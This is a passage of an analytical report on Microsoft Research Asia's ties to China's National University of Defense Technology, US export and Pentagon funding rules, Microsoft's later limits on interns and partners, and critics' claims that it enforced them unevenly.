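The limits matter more for Microsoft than for most universities because Microsoft has a great deal of unpublished code. There is no sign that it gave any to NUDT. Its claim of compliance is convincing for the papers, but only Microsoft could establish whether the claim also holds for everything the NUDT researchers saw or used.

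### How the rules stand in 2026

Export rules still don't restrict most published research, but the Pentagon has become much stricter about the research it pays for. It keeps a list of foreign institutions that it connects with "problematic activity", called the Section 1286 list after part of a 2018 defence law. By 2026 the list had grown to 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, according to the risk-data firm Kharon. At first it concentrated on bodies such as the Seven Sons and a few academies run by the PLA, as NUDT is. It now also includes leading civilian universities, such as Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong.

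Since October 2025, when the 2026 fiscal year began, the Pentagon has been barred from funding fundamental research that involves a listed institution. The ban covers grants and contracts, and forbids the use of equipment from listed institutions. The Pentagon has also warned researchers that working with anyone affiliated with a listed institution may affect their eligibility for federal money. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of "politicizing, weaponizing and instrumentalizing scientific cooperation".

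Joske found a paper by University of Manchester scientists and a visiting NUDT student that acknowledged grants from the US Air Force and Navy, so the American military was in effect helping to pay for research with the PLA. If NUDT is on the list, the new rule would prevent such funding even if the scientists published everything. The rule would not by itself stop Microsoft from spending its own money on a paper with NUDT. But it means the Pentagon no longer accepts openness, the core of Microsoft's defence in 2019, as a sufficient answer to concerns about a partner.

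### Why lawful research could still be wrong

Complying with export law does not settle whether Microsoft was complicit, because the law mostly regulates what changes hands and who receives it, rather than whether it contributes to a wrong. Microsoft would have broken the rules by sending NUDT an American-made office printer without a licence, but hardly anyone would call that complicity in repression. It could also have trained a future weapons designer while obeying every rule.

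The title pages of all three papers name NUDT, so Microsoft must have known who its partners were. It should also have known that the US government considered the university a security risk. But Microsoft could know that a partner belonged to an army without knowing that a paper on reading comprehension would help to censor or detain people. Nobody has shown that the paper did help, so the public evidence does not support Rubio's accusation of complicity in human rights abuses.

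A charge of carelessness is easier to support. It requires proof only that Microsoft helped train a researcher from a military university without properly considering where those skills might be used, not that anyone misused the research. Microsoft could have answered the charge by explaining who approved Hu's internship and what they checked beforehand.

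## What Microsoft changed afterwards, and what critics say remains

Microsoft does not appear to have publicly explained how Hu became an intern, but within a few years it had rules that would have kept NUDT students out of its Beijing laboratory.

### The restriction on interns

In spring 2022, news leaked on a student forum at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications that MSRA had stopped taking interns from certain universities. The news reached fifth place on the hot list of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, according to ChinAI. At first people understood the ban to cover the Seven Sons and the Beijing university itself. Later accounts described it as covering every university on the Entity List, which would include NUDT.

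Nobody outside Microsoft seemed sure of the details. Qbit AI thought the ban also covered Tongji and Xi'an Jiaotong universities. This puzzled Ding, because as far as he could tell neither was still on any American list. In April 2020 the US government had put both on its Unverified List, which covers foreign organizations whose use of American goods officials have been unable to check, but it had removed them that October.

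Accounts of when the ban began also conflict. Some users of the social network Weibo said it had been in place since the second half of 2021. Guolin Ke, a former MSRA employee, wrote that the clause had existed for years and traced it to 2019 reporting on the laboratory's work with Harbin Institute of Technology. He may have meant coverage of the Financial Times story, which mentioned Harbin. But one former employee's post is weak evidence of why Microsoft adopted the clause, and the growing number of Chinese universities under American export restrictions could also explain it. Microsoft may have written the clause in 2019 and enforced it strictly only later.

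The ban applied to interns but not to graduates whom MSRA hired full-time. This makes some sense if the concern is what a university learns, since interns, unlike full-time hires, usually return to their university. Some people online suggested that existing interns might be able to stay if they stopped listing their university on papers. That would not have changed what the interns learned, and it would have made the rule harder for outsiders to check.

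Chinese commenters mostly argued about who would lose from the ban. One guessed that MSRA got 30% of its people from the affected universities. Another, a student at an elite university on the Entity List, replied that Microsoft hardly mattered there, because the biggest recruiters were Huawei, then military units and state-owned companies. If that is typical, the ban denies some future military researchers experience in a leading laboratory, but it also removes one of their alternatives to military work.

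### Vancouver, and the rules on partners and topics

In June 2023 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was moving some of its best AI researchers from Beijing to a new laboratory in Vancouver. MSRA had begun applying for their visas, according to TechNode's *Microsoft to move top AI experts from China to lab in Canada* (2023). The Logic's *Microsoft plans to relocate AI researchers from Beijing to Vancouver* put the number at up to 40, citing the Financial Times's sources.

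Microsoft disputed this, telling the newspaper that the number was wrong and that there was no "so-called Vancouver Plan", Business2Community reported. But it confirmed that it was opening a Vancouver laboratory aligned with MSRA, staffed from its laboratories around the world, including those in China. The two accounts therefore differ more over the move's scale and purpose than over whether staff would move. Moving researchers to Canada also does not determine whom they may work with. The lighting paper's two NUDT authors, for example, were also at a university near Vancouver.

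Microsoft gave its clearest account of the rules on partners later that year. After the Senate hearing on AI in September 2023, Smith (2023) sent the senators written answers. He wrote that Microsoft's controls on AI work in China went beyond what the law required, and described three restrictions on MSRA:

- It does no joint research with people who study or work at Chinese military institutes, and gives them no internships, fellowships or research grants.
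- It does not partner with academics in China who work for a university on the Entity List or the Unverified List.
- It does not undertake "such collaborations" in China on sensitive uses of AI, such as facial recognition or synthetic media (images, video or sound that a computer generates).

The first restriction, on partners, would have ruled out all three of the 2018 papers and Hu's internship, and so prevented the controversy. The third would probably have ruled out none of the papers, because the lighting method doesn't recognise people and the other two papers are about text. By 2023 Microsoft was refusing partners like the National University of Defense Technology even for the kind of open, fundamental research it had defended in 2019.

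The second restriction covers academics "in China", so it might not stop a project with a Harbin researcher visiting a Canadian university. Smith also did not define "sensitive" or say who at Microsoft checks proposed projects.

### The debate over closing the laboratory

In January 2024 The New York Times reported that Microsoft's leaders, including Smith and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, had been debating the laboratory's future, and described limits on its research. According to *Microsoft in China*, a critical study by the American consultancy Horizon Advisory, a Microsoft spokesperson suggested that the laboratory could not do research on facial recognition, synthetic media or quantum computing, and that it could not hire or work with students from universities linked to the Chinese military.

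This differs a little from what Smith had told the Senate. Quantum computing was a new restricted topic. The limits on topics now seemed to cover all the laboratory's work, whereas Smith had described limits on collaborations. "Military-linked" could also include far more universities than "military institutes", depending on who decides what counts as a link.

The discussions had included closing or moving the laboratory, but four people told The New York Times that the leadership supported staying, according to The Daily Wire's *AI Industry's Ties To China Likely To Come Under Congressional Scrutiny*. But Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, said there had been "no discussion or advocacy to close Microsoft Research Asia" and that the company was "as committed as ever" to it. Smith argued that "countries succeed when they learn from the world".

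Senator Hawley answered on social media the next day, "Shut it down." As quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Beijing AI Lab Faces Mounting Pressure Amid US-China Tech War*, he added that no American company "should be partnering with China in any way on AI". This goes much further than Rubio's complaint in 2019, which was about work with the military. If Hawley is right, it makes little difference how carefully Microsoft chooses its Chinese partners. Few of the arguments about the three papers would support his position, however, because they concern what NUDT is and what it might have gained.

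### Ten papers that seem to break the rules

Horizon Advisory tested Microsoft's assurances against the laboratory's publications. It counted at least ten papers since March 2024 on facial recognition or synthetic media with MSRA authors, and reported that nine also had authors from one of three universities under American sanctions: Beihang, Harbin, and the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC). It concluded that Microsoft enforced its limits inconsistently at best. It did not connect NUDT with any of the ten papers.

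The titles suggest that "facial recognition" is the wrong label for them. Eight are about generating or editing images, video or 3D objects. For example, *MicroCinema* and *ART•V* turn a written description into a video, and *HORIZON* creates panoramas. A ninth, *SpeechLM*, is about training speech models with text that has no matching recordings. It has no obvious connection to faces and only a loose one to synthetic media.

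The tenth paper, *PersonMAE* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), is much more worrying. It presents a method for re-identifying people across cameras. (Its lead author is Hezhen Hu, not the Minghao Hu who wrote the reading papers.) The method takes two regions from a picture of a person and trains a neural network to predict the whole of one from the other, both its pixels and a more abstract description of what they show. This teaches the network features that help to identify someone even when an object hides part of the body.

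On one standard test, the method's mean average precision, which measures how high the right matches rank in search results, was 79.8%, 8 points above the previous best. On another test, in which objects partly hide the people, it scored 69.5%, an improvement of 5.3 points.

Re-identification counts as surveillance research even under Acharya and colleagues' narrow definition, which probably excludes the lighting method. A camera network that can re-identify people can follow someone across a city without a clear view of their face. Horizon Advisory also quotes a 2022 paper, co-written by an MSRA researcher, that called re-identification "a key link in intelligent video surveillance systems". *PersonMAE* is therefore closer to surveillance technology than any of the three papers behind the 2019 controversy, though it drew far less attention.

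Whether these papers broke Microsoft's rules depends on dates and definitions. Researchers usually finish a paper months before a journal or conference publishes it. *PersonMAE* was posted online by November 2023, so it falls within Horizon's period only if counted by its later publication date. USTC came under sanctions only in May 2024, according to Horizon Advisory, so an earlier paper with its academics would not have broken the rule about listed universities. Timing does not excuse the papers with Beihang and Harbin, because both universities were under sanctions by March 2023. Both also belong to the Seven Sons, whose students MSRA had reportedly stopped taking as interns by 2022.

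The rule on topics is harder to get around because it seems to apply whether or not the partner is on a list. If text-to-video counts as synthetic media, as it would under most definitions, collaborating on it with any Chinese university would seem to break the rule Smith described. Microsoft might have meant something narrower, such as fake footage of real people. It might also say, correctly, that re-identification is not facial recognition, but a ban on identifying people by their faces would not protect anyone from being followed if they could still be identified by their clothes and build.

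Microsoft does not appear to have answered the count publicly. Horizon is not neutral. Picarsic (2025), one of its founders, argued in the conservative outlet Townhall that Microsoft's position was "becoming untenable" and that it should "pick a side" between the United States and China. Horizon's study also repeats the old error that the 2019 story was about facial recognition papers. But the ten papers are public, and anyone can check their title pages. They are reasonable grounds to doubt that Microsoft applied its limits on topics as broadly as it described them. They are weaker evidence that it ignored its limits on partners, and they don't show that it kept working with NUDT.

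### Teaching and products

Joint papers are the easiest research ties for outsiders to find because they list the authors' employers. Microsoft's researchers also taught people in Chinese companies, which leaves fewer traces. In 2018 they ran a week-long AI course with staff of Beyondsoft, a Beijing contractor, according to Horizon Advisory. The following year The New York Times reported that Beyondsoft employed thousands of people to censor the internet. Microsoft was also a partner in an AI institute in Shanghai that opened in May 2019, a month after the Financial Times story. Microsoft's researchers taught classes there for computer scientists from INESA, a city-owned conglomerate whose businesses include video surveillance.

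Kania had warned that machine reading could help censors. A course for a censorship contractor's engineers could do so more directly than two papers on answering questions about English passages. Horizon did not show that anyone used the course for censorship, and Beyondsoft also does much ordinary software work, a large part of it for Microsoft. But the restrictions Smith listed all concern academic partners, so they would not obviously apply to either company.

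NUDT does appear elsewhere in Horizon's study. In 2018 Microsoft admitted LongRiver, a company in Sichuan, to a partner programme for HoloLens, its headset that overlays computer images on the real world. LongRiver advertised a long-term relationship with NUDT and sold training systems for military use. It said that experts assembled by NUDT approved one of its simulators that year. In December 2023 Chinese military television showed an air force technician servicing an engine with a HoloLens 2. This is a commercial tie, and it is unclear what Microsoft knew about LongRiver's military customers. But the footage is evidence that the Chinese military has used a Microsoft product, and nobody has produced evidence that it has used the research in the three papers.

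### Microsoft's position in 2026

Microsoft has been reducing its presence in China for several years. In 2024 it offered jobs abroad to 700 to 800 of its cloud and AI employees there, according to GZERO Media's *Is it time for US AI companies to leave China?*. Feng's *Microsoft has limited exposure to China, but US lawmakers still raise questions* reports that in June of that year, Smith told a House committee there were reasons to stay, although the company was shrinking its Chinese engineering team.

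Some of the cuts affected research more directly. Media reports in March 2025 said that Microsoft had closed an AI laboratory in Shanghai. This was probably not MSRA's own Shanghai branch, which MSRA still lists on its website. In April, the South China Morning Post reported that Microsoft had stopped providing Microsoft 365 software to Sun Yat-sen University. Trivium China guessed in *Is Microsoft quiet-quitting China?* (2025) that the company was lowering its risk of breaching American sanctions.

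In August 2026 Reuters reported that Microsoft had shut at least 15 branch offices and joint ventures in China over five years. In AsiaOne's version of the report, *Microsoft retreats in China* (2026), five people at the company described a strategy of retreat. One said Microsoft had considered leaving the Chinese market altogether in 2023 because some executives thought it brought too much political risk for too little money. China provided only 1.5% of the company's revenue. Lee's January 2024 denial looks narrow in light of this, but it could still be accurate, since Microsoft could have left the market and kept the laboratory.

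Microsoft stayed in China partly because it earned good money from Chinese firms that need Western technology for their business abroad, such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Two people also told Reuters that Microsoft wanted access to China's engineers. This second reason is the most relevant to MSRA, which Microsoft opened in 1998 partly to gain access to talent. Rules about universities restrict that access, because many of the best engineers study at the universities Microsoft is supposed to avoid. A Microsoft spokesperson said the company remained committed to the Chinese market but did not answer questions about its internal deliberations.

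MSRA has grown outside China. In September 2026 Microsoft Research's *One year in* (2026) marked the first anniversary of its Singapore laboratory, which works with government, universities and industry there. The laboratory gives Microsoft another place to recruit and do research in Asia, but it has not replaced Beijing. In July 2025 MSRA still had a manager for relations with universities in central and southern China, according to Microsoft Research (2025). That October it was advertising for researchers and interns in Beijing, including for work on computer vision.

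Hawley wants Microsoft to close the Beijing laboratory. Horizon Advisory wants the company to move beyond the Chinese market, but it also makes a more modest request for a full, verified account of Microsoft's research and government partnerships in China. For MSRA, that account could start by listing the universities its researchers and interns come from, the projects they work on, and any exceptions Microsoft has made to its rules.
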